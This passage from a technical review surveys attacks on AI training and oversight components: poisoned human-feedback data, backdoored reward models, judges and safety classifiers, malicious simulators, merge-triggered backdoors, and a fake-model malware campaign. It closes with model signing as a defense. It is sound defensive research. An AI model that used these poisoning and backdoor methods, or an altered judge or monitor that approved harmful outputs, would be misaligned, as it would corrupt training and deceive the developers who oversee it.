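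Much of this protection comes from the drift penalty. If the developer halves β to 0.25, the swap multiplies the odds by almost 3,000, and the response that started at 0.01% ends up at 23%.

Real training only approaches the optimum. If the policy writes eight responses to each prompt and 0.01% of its responses are bad, only about one prompt in 1,250 will produce a bad response that the reward model can reward. A short run might barely increase behavior this rare. But the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network rewarded for bad answers to some prompts may start giving them to others too.

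### Poisoned preferences that reach the reward model but not the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured the two stages of the damage separately. Their models were versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards. Their attacker was one of the people paid to compare responses. The experiment went like this:

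1. They took Anthropic's public comparisons of harmless and harmful responses, about 42,500 in all.
2. In a chosen share of them, they added a trigger to the prompt and marked the more harmful response as the better one.
3. They trained reward models on the result and tested them on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the trigger.
4. They trained policies against the poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models, then had a clean reward model score the policies' answers to 224 prompts, again with and without the trigger.

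Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward models' accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. The models then preferred the harmful response slightly more often than not. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

The policies were much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor reached them only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, at both model sizes. The reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell only from 30% to 28% as poisoning rose from 4% to 5%, so accuracy doesn't explain this threshold. Rando and Tramèr point to two other effects of the added poisoning. The reward model favored the wrong responses by a wider margin, and the policy trained on more triggered prompts, because the experiment used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy.

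With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor didn't transfer to the policy after one pass of reinforcement learning. It did after two passes, although it was weaker than with 5% poisoned. The backdoor also transferred at 3% when only conversations about murder were poisoned, but it then had little effect on other subjects.

Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker, and they suggest that this kind of training may be inherently robust to small amounts of poison. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives reason for caution, with an attacker who used no trigger and chose which labels to flip with an algorithm instead of at random. In a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to promote the attacker's chosen outcome nearly 100% of the time. Wu, Wang and colleagues also report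 a significant effect on policies trained with that reward model. The existing defenses they tried made almost no difference in that case.

### What the policy has to be writing already

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, came close to measuring the threshold that the worked example implies. They tried to make a policy mention a particular company, organization or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. They tested 24 cases, combining six targets, two sentiments and two public datasets. They added poisoned comparisons amounting to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other.

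The poisoned reward models scored the planted responses higher than good ones between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. Their accuracy on clean comparisons changed by no more than 0.2 points.

The policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, then learned by best-of-N. It wrote 32 responses to each prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share of answers with the intended kind of mention rises and reaches at least 10%. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 cases had met that standard. In ten of the 12 favorable cases, the policy mentioned the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with it. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% of answers or less.

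In many of the successful attacks, the policy already made the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its responses before the first round. No attack that started above that level failed. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that someone who can poison only the reward model would probably need a starting frequency above that level to succeed.

A figure of this size is plausible because a reward model can pick a response containing the mention only if the policy produces one. If 5.3% of responses contain the mention, and the mentions are spread evenly over the prompts, a set of 32 responses contains at least one about 82% of the time. At 1% this falls to 27%, and at 0.01% to 0.3%. The threshold would therefore change with the number of responses per prompt, the number of rounds and the training method, so 5.3% isn't a general safety limit.

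Some of these policies started from a poisoned model, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted responses into the earlier training stage, where the policy copies good answers. This made the planted responses more frequent from the start. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's early responses, it picked few of the planted ones. They therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

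Image generators seem to follow the same pattern. In *BADREWARD*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned reward models for text-to-image systems, using only targets that the clean generator already sometimes produced.

### Tampering with the training software

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), the attacker controls the training library instead of the data. The user supplies unaltered comparisons, but the altered library finds those on a chosen topic and reverses their labels before it trains the reward model. A developer who checked the dataset on disk would find nothing wrong. RLHF libraries are widely used, and the paper cites over 8 million downloads for one of them, TRL.

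In their scenario, the user wanted to reduce hate speech, which appeared in a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons. When the library reversed the labels on all of those comparisons, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one small reward model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for another. They then trained three GPT-2 models of 117 to 762 million parameters. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to the policies trained on manipulated rewards, and the scores shifted noticeably even when the library had reversed only a quarter of the hate speech labels, or about 6% of the dataset.

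This experiment gives the weakest evidence about the size of the effect. Even the clean reward models were right only about two-thirds of the time, each policy trained for a single pass, and the shift followed no consistent pattern across the three models. But the experiment does show that checking the data and the finished reward model's origin can miss tampering in the program that connects them.

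### Altering the reward model itself

In all these experiments, the attacker had to influence the reward model indirectly, by corrupting its training, whereas someone who alters the released file controls the scores directly. The closest published match to a tampered artifact is the attack in the 2023 poster *BadGPT*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker publishes a backdoored reward model and a victim downloads it to train a policy.

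Shi and colleagues used a backdoored reward model to train GPT-2 to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The reward model was 92.5% accurate on normal reviews, compared with 92.7% for a clean one, but it gave the wrong preference on 97.2% of reviews containing the attacker's trigger. After training, the policy gave the attacker's answer on 98.4% of reviews with the trigger. Its accuracy on normal reviews was 92.6%, about one point lower than after training with a clean reward model.

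These numbers look far worse than Rando and Tramèr's, but the task was much easier to corrupt. It has only two possible answers, so an untrained policy will often give the wrong one, which training can then reward. The backdoor also had to be active during the policy's training, so Shi and colleagues put the trigger in the training prompts. A publisher who supplies only the reward model doesn't control the developer's prompts. If the trigger never appears in them, the backdoor never changes a score, so it doesn't affect the policy.

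A bias that applies to ordinary prompts doesn't have this limitation. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two strong public Skywork reward models a little further on 1,000 pairs of responses from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful advice marked as better. They then tested the models on pairs from seven other fields, such as law, sports and home repairs.

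The original Llama-based model preferred the sound advice in every pair. It preferred the harmful advice in 86% of pairs from the other fields after the medical training, and in 97% after the financial training. Puri and Prakash also trained a separate copy to prefer politer medical answers. That copy still preferred sound advice in about 90% of pairs, so the harmful content of the training examples caused most of the reversal.

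Scores on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, were only weak evidence of tampering. The two altered Llama models scored 78.5 and 79.0, compared with 83.8 for the original. The untouched Qwen-based model from the same series scored 77.9, so a developer choosing between downloads by overall score would have picked an altered model over it. Scores in the safety category fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but from a high starting score of 96.3.

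Puri and Prakash measured what the reward models prefer, so the effect on a policy has to be estimated. The original model scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average, while the altered ones scored harmful advice only about 3 points higher. With β at 0.5 and unscaled scores, even this smaller gap multiplies the odds of harmful advice in the formula by about 400, which would raise a response's probability from 0.01% to 4%, or from 1% to 80%. Many training programs also rescale the scores to a standard spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, which would undo some of the shrinkage in the gap.

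The shrinkage might help someone who has a trusted copy to compare against, because a drop in the typical gap from 37 points to 3 is easy to measure. But the gap also shrank in the politeness model, so the shrinkage is evidence that somebody trained the reward model further, but not of why they did.

On broad, open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the altered Llama models scored the harmful response higher in only 17% and 37% of pairs. A policy trained on them might therefore give bad practical advice but still discuss general topics normally.

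### How far the experiments carry over

The table compares the experiments that went on to train a language-model policy and reported its behavior in detail.

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Largest policy | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Some comparisons, whose prompts the policy also trained on | 13 billion parameters | Large with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned | Backdoor with about 5% poisoned |
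| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% to 4.6% added comparisons, plus examples for the policy to copy | 11 billion | Preferred planted responses 80% to 95% of the time | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
| Entezami and Naseh | The training library | 762 million | Accuracy down 3 to 7 points | Lower scores from a clean reward model |
| Shi and colleagues | The reward model and the trigger in training prompts | 1.5 billion | 97% success on triggered reviews | 98% success on triggered reviews |

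Someone who alters a downloaded reward model is in some ways better placed than these attackers who poison training data. An attacker who can change the finished weights, or a template or loading script that determines the score, doesn't need to corrupt 5% of a dataset, which is the main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's results. The 5% threshold is therefore no reason for a developer to trust a reward model downloaded from a stranger.

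An attacker who alters the reward model file is worse off in other ways, because the developer chooses the prompts, the value of β, the length of training and the model that becomes the policy. Several published attacks also relied on influencing one of these. An assistant that has already gone through safety training refuses most plainly harmful requests, so the altered reward model would have few harmful responses to reward. Subtler faults, such as flattery, a preference for a brand or slightly careless advice, already appear in the policy's output, so they would be easier to amplify.

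*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that a backdoor is difficult to plant through a reward model. The study compared three ways of planting one in the same kind of model, with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples. Training the policy to copy bad answers was the most efficient. Using a reward model was the least effective, even though the researchers poisoned both its training data and the policy's prompts. But they too relied on poisoned data, and a reward model altered to give larger false scores would send a stronger signal than theirs did.

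The policies in the table are all much smaller than current frontier models. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what happens at hundreds of billions.

### Tampering that leaves the grader intact

Replacing a reward model with a grader avoids the problem of preferences hidden in a network's weights. But the grader only scores what happens in the environment, and someone could alter the environment's tasks and tools. In two studies from 2026, changing them corrupted a policy while the grader still worked correctly.

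Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied robots and video games. A *simulator* receives the policy's action and returns the next state of a virtual world, while the developer training the policy often computes the reward separately in their own code. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a simulator that can neither see nor change the rewards. In a small share of steps, the simulator shows the policy a trigger and causes a bad outcome unless the policy takes the action the attacker chose. The honest reward function gives these bad outcomes low scores, which teaches the policy to take that action when it sees the trigger.

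The attack worked in all nine of the main test environments:

- In three simulated movement tasks and two robot tasks, the policies took the chosen action in 92% to 99% of triggered situations. The trigger appeared in 1% of steps in the movement tasks.
- In four Atari games, they did so in 98% to nearly 100% of cases, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps.
- On the normal task, average performance was never more than about 11% below that of clean policies, and in some environments it was higher.

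The researchers also ran the two robot policies on real robots. One robot was supposed to cross an intersection safely but drove into another robot when the trigger appeared. The other was carrying a ball to a table when it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

Rathbun and colleagues know of no defense that applies directly. Existing defenses need clean training data for comparison, which a developer who relies on the malicious simulator doesn't have. The changes also resemble the random variations that honest simulators add to make policies more robust. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect, though they warn that inspection can fail.

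The success rates probably don't transfer directly to language models. An Atari game offers few possible actions, so a policy that starts by exploring at random will soon try the one the attacker wants. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses and starts with strong tendencies toward some of them, so it may take much longer to try the one the attacker wants. The underlying point still applies, because a coding environment also determines what happens after each action, and a correct grader will reward whatever succeeds there.

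Guo and colleagues demonstrated something similar with language models trained with graders on problems in mathematics, science and programming, a method often called training with *verifiable rewards*. They added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the total, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. Each poisoned task paired a problem with a harmful request, and a policy that refused the request also lost the reward for solving the problem. They did not alter the grader, which checked the final answers correctly throughout.

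After training on a set of mathematics tasks containing poisoned ones, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters produced harmful output for 64% to 76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 11% to 26% after training on clean tasks. Mathematics scores were at most 0.4 points lower than after clean training, and safety scores without the trigger were at most 0.6 points lower. The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the training set, so adding clean tasks didn't dilute the effect.

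The results also fit the worked example, since the reward could strengthen harmful behavior only where some already existed. Guo and colleagues sampled many responses from ordinary safety-trained models and found that harmful ones occurred, but rarely. They then kept only tasks on which other models had sometimes produced a harmful response together with a correct answer. Without this filter, success on one set of harmful requests fell from 59% to 9%.

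Defenses designed for other attacks reduced the success rate by only about 10% on average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs long, unusual instructions in the prompt, which are easier to notice than a single odd word. Someone who read through the tasks before training would have a fair chance of finding these instructions, but reviewing only the grader's code would not reveal them.

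### Accidental reward errors

The clearest account of a policy trained on reversed scores comes from a coding mistake. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text in a style that people preferred, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English instead of the gibberish they would have expected, but training now favored the responses that people rated worst. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

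The bug ran overnight, and the team discovered the result only after training had finished. A single wrong sign in the code between the reward model and the policy had reversed a good set of preferences, although the reward model was sound and nobody had tampered with anything. OpenAI lists the system's fragility among the project's lessons, noting that a machine learning bug in any component would break the whole system.

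This error was easy to recognize once somebody looked at the output. The error behind OpenAI's goblins was subtler and took several model releases to trace.

The formula suggests that a small error can grow from one model to the next. Suppose a reward model scores responses with a harmless verbal habit half a point too high, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the habit by e, or about 2.7, so a habit found in 1% of responses rises to 2.7%, a change few people would notice. If the next model learns from the first one's answers and trains on the same reward, it starts at 2.7% and ends at about 7%. A third model trained the same way reaches 17%. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because each new model's reference already contains the habit.

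## What a tampered judge or safety classifier does

Developers also use judges and classifiers to select training text, choose between finished models and screen outputs. Errors in these uses don't pass through the reward signal, so they have different effects, and different people can notice them.

### Filtering training data

There is far too much web text for people to read, so developers often let a small classifier decide what to keep. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

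1. The developer trains a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large collection of mostly poor ones.
2. The classifier scores every document in the large collection.
3. The developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring fraction.

Anyone can download such a classifier. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests three, including FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value from 0 to 5. All three build on a model with only 110 million parameters. The makers of Llama 3 and SmolLM3 used this kind of filtering, so one small file can affect what much larger models learn.

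Suppose someone altered a filter to give low scores to documents about one drug's side effects. A model trained on the remaining text would know less about those side effects, and its answers would not reveal why. If those documents made up 0.01% of the collection, removing them all would lower the share of documents kept by at most 0.01 percentage points. The developer would have to compare the rejected documents by subject to find the gap. Even then, the gap might not look suspicious, because the genuine FineWeb-Edu also favors some subjects over others.

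A filter can also let in text that it should reject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing their content. With a pass mark of 3, the classifiers then admitted 5% to 7% of the documents they had originally scored 2 or lower. Nobody had tampered with these classifiers. Part of the problem was their training labels, which came from another language model. When people rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. A judge's errors can therefore pass into a filter, and then into the training data of a model that the judge never scored.

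*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) simulated mistakes by flipping labels at random and found that filtering was highly sensitive to this noise, although even bad classifiers could be made into good filters. Tampering could be harder to correct for than random noise, because an altered filter could admit everything on one subject.

Developers also use safety classifiers to check fine-tuning datasets. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) ran Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable safety classifier, on a dataset built to weaken a model's safety training with harmless-looking examples. Llama Guard flagged 0.0% of them, compared with 100% of an openly harmful dataset. It was working as intended, since it judges examples one at a time. Because an untampered classifier can return 0.0% on such data, the same result from a tampered one wouldn't stand out.

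### Choosing between models

Before a release, a developer may have a judge score several candidate models on the same prompts and pick the one with the highest average. A small error in the judge changes this choice only if the leading scores are close. Suppose fair scoring on a 10-point scale would give model A 7.0 and model B 6.8, but an altered judge adds a point whenever an answer recommends a certain company. If 5% of A's answers and 30% of B's do so, the averages become 7.05 and 7.10, and the developer releases the worse model. If A had led by 0.3 points under fair scoring, the developer would still have chosen it.

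Users of model B would be unlikely to notice, because they never see model A's answers. The developer could find the error by having people or an unrelated judge score the same answers.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, carried out the main experiment on tampered judges:

1. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to score answers from 1 to 5. They altered 10% of its training examples to teach it to give high scores to answers containing a trigger.
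2. They trained a second model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to put the trigger in every answer.
3. They had the judge score this model's answers to the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. For comparison, they ran the same test with untampered versions of both models.

They repeated this at three levels of access to the judge's training data. The table shows results for the trigger type that worked best at the highest level.

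| Access | What the attacker controls | Example | Average score, clean and tampered | Answers given the top score after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The text of some examples | Planting text on websites that a developer later collects | 1.31 and 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial | The text and the scores of some examples | Working as a dishonest annotator | 1.35 and 2.96 | 25% |
| Full | The text, the scores and the choice of examples to alter | Publishing a tampered judge | 1.51 and 4.90 | 93.8% |

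A downloaded judge that has been altered corresponds to the full-access setting that Tong and colleagues tested. In that test, the altered judge gave a poor model an almost perfect score. GPT-4o-mini, which they used as an outside judge, gave the same model an average of 1.61.

The other two trigger types also worked with full access, raising the average scores to 4.0 and 4.71. With minimal access they slightly lowered the scores, so only one trigger type supports the paper's claim that even the weakest attacker can inflate scores. Judges based on Qwen and Llama 3 were also vulnerable, with average scores of 4.81 and 4.69 under full access.

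Altering 1% of the examples raised the score from 1.4 to 4.6 according to the main text, or from 2.03 to 4.54 according to the appendix. The appendix also shows that the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini on answers without the trigger fell from 45% to 22.5%, which a careful user might notice. For the judge in the table's last row, agreement rose from 42.5% to 45%, a difference of two answers out of 80, so there was no such warning sign.

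Some judges pick the better of two answers instead of giving scores. When the attacker had full access, a tampered judge of this kind preferred the attacker's model to Google's Gemma 9B in 95% of cases, up from 22.5%. This worked with only one of the three trigger types, and with the other two the attacker's model won less often than before.

Tong and colleagues also tampered with a ranker, the model that decides which documents a language model reads in systems that look up information before answering. After they altered 20,000 of the ranker's 200,000 training passages, it put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean ranker. A user might see a well-written answer with a source, and wouldn't know which better documents the ranker had placed lower.

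The main limitation of *BadJudge* is that the attacker also controls the model being judged. This is realistic for a public leaderboard that anyone can enter, but less so for a developer comparing versions of their own model, because those versions would not normally produce the trigger. An attacker could influence that comparison only with a bias that affects ordinary answers, like the one in Puri and Prakash's reward models. The judges were also small, and 80 prompts are too few to measure modest changes in agreement.

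Few researchers have followed up on this work. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, screened 863 publications and found 45 relevant to the security of judges, including many that only use judges as security tools. They also note that judges label data and monitor AI agents. An altered judge used for monitoring could approve an agent's harmful action as it happens.

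### Screening outputs

A safety classifier can mistakenly block a harmless question or let a harmful answer through. A user whose harmless question is blocked may complain, but someone who asked for a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which tests audits of text classifiers, lists human review and appeals among its example safeguards, but appeals mainly reveal harmless questions that were blocked.

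Tong and colleagues tampered with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard by altering 10% of its training data. It then passed 82.87% of toxic prompts containing the trigger as safe, according to the results table. That figure is probably the most reliable, though the abstract gives 89% and the text gives 82.9% and 83.9%. The clean classifier already missed 45.03% of these prompts, so out of 1,000 it would stop about 550, and the tampered one about 171. Both versions were 92.7% accurate on ordinary prompts.

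Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, studied classifiers that developers regularly retrain on newly discovered attacks, a method that Anthropic uses in production. Poisoning 1% of the training data of Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, could cause either kind of mistake:

- The classifier blocked up to 100% of harmless questions in a chosen format, such as multiple choice.
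- When the researchers targeted one academic subject at a time, it blocked 77.8% of harmless questions on that subject on average, but only 4.7% on other subjects.
- It missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a trigger.

Huang and colleagues point out that a provider is less likely to notice tampering that targets a narrower set of requests. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 1% of requests, and someone makes it block every question about a company that appears in 0.1% of them. The overall rate rises to about 1.1%, but the company's customers can no longer get answers to questions about it. They might blame the chatbot or the company before anyone suspects the classifier.

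These classifiers were trained on poisoned data, whereas Dabholkar and colleagues edited the finished weights of image-safety classifiers, changing less than 0.03% of them. The altered classifiers still passed at least 95% of marked images under moderation policies that were not used in the editing. A company that downloads such a classifier and writes its own policy would therefore still have the backdoor.

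A classifier can also lose its protective effect by accident. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples, as a company might to adapt one to its field. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 deteriorated only partly by the study's internal measures. The refusal rates are rough because they come from keyword searches of replies to just 20 prompts.

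Granite Guardian's replies all became ambiguous, rather than approving the harmful prompts, so the result would depend on the program using it. A program that blocks anything without a clear approval would block everything, and somebody would notice within minutes. One that blocks only on a clear refusal would let everything through.

Few studies have altered a finished safety classifier. Besides Dabholkar and colleagues' experiment, the clearest 2026 example is the moderation adapter that began letting forbidden requests through after quantization. No published experiment appears to have altered a data filter.

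### Averaging the weights of several judges

Tong and colleagues' preferred defense is to average the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, a simple form of *model merging*. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, and Δ_A and Δ_B for the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy, the merged judge has the weights

θ = θ₀ + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B

Each judge's changes count only half, including any that create a backdoor. Abilities that both judges learned in similar ways can survive because the two halves add up, so a backdoor that both learned in the same way could survive too.

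Tong and colleagues merged two tampered judges, one that scores answers and one that compares pairs. On the scoring task, the share of top scores fell from 93.8% to 0%, and the average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose from 45% to 53.8%. The paper's claim that merging reduces the attack's success to nearly zero comes from the scoring task. The appendix reports that the merged judge still preferred the attacker's model in 58.8% of pairwise comparisons, down from 95% but well above the clean judge's 22.5%.

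A developer who downloads a single judge has nothing to merge it with. A second judge would need the same base model and the same arrangement of weights, which may be impossible to find for an unusual design like ArmoRM. The developer could train one, which took Tong and colleagues about five hours on four graphics processors, but a developer who has trained a judge on trusted data has less need for the download. Averaging the download with its base model, which Tong and colleagues didn't test, would also halve the backdoor, but it would halve everything the judge had learned about judging.

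Later studies have both supported merging as a defense and found ways around it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a backdoored language model with clean ones using four common methods. An ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before merging stopped working completely, but one designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, created a backdoor that appears only after merging. On its own, the altered model refused every harmful request in their test, with or without the trigger. When they averaged it with one other model, the trigger produced harmful answers 91.67% of the time. The rate was 87.5% with three models in the average, 16.67% with four, 4.17% with five, and zero with six or seven.

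Both studies tested general language models, not judges. Their results suggest that merging two judge models is a reasonable precaution against an attacker who didn't expect it, but that an attacker who expected the merge could plant a backdoor that it activates. Averaging five or more models would be safer, but few developers have five judges built on the same base model. Chen and colleagues advise testing models before and after a merge.

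A developer can also combine the judges' scores instead of their weights, which doesn't require a shared base model. If three unrelated judges give an answer 2, 2 and 5, the median is 2, so one tampered judge can't raise the result. However, the developer has to run all three judges for every answer.

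## Signatures and provenance attestations

Combining several judges limits the damage one altered judge can do, but it's better not to load the altered judge at all. A signature lets a developer check, before loading a model, that its files are the ones a particular publisher released.

### Signing and checking a model

Signing relies on a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. A publisher signs a model in four steps:

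1. The publisher's signing program computes the hash of every file in the release.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The check before loading takes three:

1. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it appears in the log.
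2. It hashes every downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest.
3. It loads the model only if all the hashes match and the folder contains no files missing from the manifest.

Without the check for extra files, an attacker could leave the signed files alone and add a new Python file next to them.

Publishing a plain list of hashes on the model's page gives much weaker protection than signing the files, because someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace a file and its hash together. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point out in *Sentry* that users cannot be sure that the checksums on a Hugging Face model card are true. To forge a signature, an intruder who had taken over the account or broken into the hub itself would also need the publisher's signing key, which the publisher can keep away from the hub.

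Sigstore, an open-source signing service, frees publishers from having to keep a signing key safe for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes how it works. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as the GitHub identity of an automated build system, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The publisher signs the model with the key, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the event. Users then check which account signed the model instead of keeping track of keys.

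This makes the login the weak point, since anyone who controls the account can sign. But a signature must appear in the log to pass verification, so a publisher who monitors the log can spot signatures they didn't make.

### Who signs models

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a standard format for model signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works with ordinary keys, the certificates companies already use, and Sigstore. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Nvidia uses this format to sign every model it publishes in its own catalog, NGC.

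Hugging Face does not appear to have stated publicly that it verifies OMS signatures on the models it hosts. Users should therefore expect to verify signatures themselves, if the publisher has signed the model. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, could change this, since Nvidia already signs its own models.

A signature stops applying once somebody modifies the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that each round of fine-tuning or quantization produces new files that need new hashes and a new signature. If Meta signed a Llama model and someone else fine-tuned it into a reward model, Meta's signature would not cover the result.

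### The cost of hashing

A program has to read every byte of a file to hash it. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At that rate, ArmoRM's 15 GB of weights would take about 45 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara estimate several minutes for a 100 GB model, and warn that a company checking dozens of model variants a day could use hours of computing time.

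A 45-second check hardly matters for a training run that loads one reward model and then lasts for days, but it matters more to a team that checks its models constantly. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking a model every time it loads, because insiders like the intern at ByteDance can alter a file after it has passed an earlier check.

Ordinary hashing is slow for large files because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses a *Merkle tree* instead, which lets a graphics processor do most of the work in parallel:

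1. Sentry loads the weights into the graphics processor's memory.
2. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once.
3. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left.

GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so it needs about 20 rounds of pairing. In the tests with SHA-3, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The gain was smaller with the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up. It was at most 30-fold on the main test machine and 52-fold on a data-center graphics processor. A 30-fold gain would cut a 45-second check to under two seconds.

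Hashing the weights after they load prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and the load. But for a model, Sentry hashes only the weights, so the template, tokenizer and Python files need a separate check. A Merkle tree gives a different hash from the ordinary method, so the publisher and the user have to agree which to use.

### Signing only the weights

Suppose the publisher of a reward model like ArmoRM signs the weight files but not the chat template or the Python file that combines the model's ratings into a score. An attacker then steals the publisher's hub password and edits the Python file to add 0.10 to the score of any long answer.

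A user downloads the model and runs a verification program, which hashes all 15 GB of weights, finds that every hash matches and reports a valid signature. The program has checked well over 99% of the bytes, but not the model's code, which has been altered. The user then scores two answers to the same question. The genuine code would give the short answer 0.70 and the long one 0.65, but the altered code gives the long one 0.75. Training on these scores pushes the policy toward the worse answer.

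The table shows what each kind of signature would reveal if the attacker doesn't have the signing key.

| What changed | Only the weights signed | Every file in the repository signed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Detected | Detected |
| Chat template or tokenizer | Missed | Detected |
| Python file in the repository | Missed | Detected |
| Python file in a second repository named in the configuration | Missed | Missed, unless the user checks that repository too |
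| The training data, before the publisher trained and signed the model | Missed | Missed |

Arif and colleagues tested partial signing against altered wrappers and configuration files. Without any defense, the altered behavior reached the final output in 91% to 100% of cases across their five main models. When the signature covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and configuration, the rate was still 75% to 82%.

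Even that drop may have little to do with signing, because a signature on the weights doesn't affect what an unsigned wrapper does. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to the way programs format, parse and filter the output. They say that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack by construction, since the altered wrapper would no longer match its hash. This works only if the user insists on the original developer's signature. In their scenario, a malicious developer uploads a modified copy of a genuine model and could sign the whole copy under another name.

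### Knowing whose signature to expect

In September 2026, somebody began uploading fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model to Hugging Face. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The fakes posed as small test models and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the repository's Python code ran before any model loaded. The code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

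The most popular fake contained no model, yet it had 28,412 downloads by October 28. The fakes had more than 32,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag them. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

Signatures alone wouldn't have stopped this campaign. The attacker could have signed every fake with a new account, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted them. The program has to check that Alibaba's Qwen team signed the model. Even then, a user might not expect Alibaba's signature on a small test model, because people often get those from third parties.

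The user also has to learn the signer's name from somewhere other than the repository. If OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter had named the model's signer, the impostor that HiddenLayer reported could have put a different name in the copied card. The maker's website is a safer source. Someone who already has a trustworthy version can record who signed it and reject later versions signed by anyone else.

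That last precaution doesn't help against a publisher who was dishonest from the start. The account that Düzgün caught replacing clean chat templates with malicious ones could have signed both versions.

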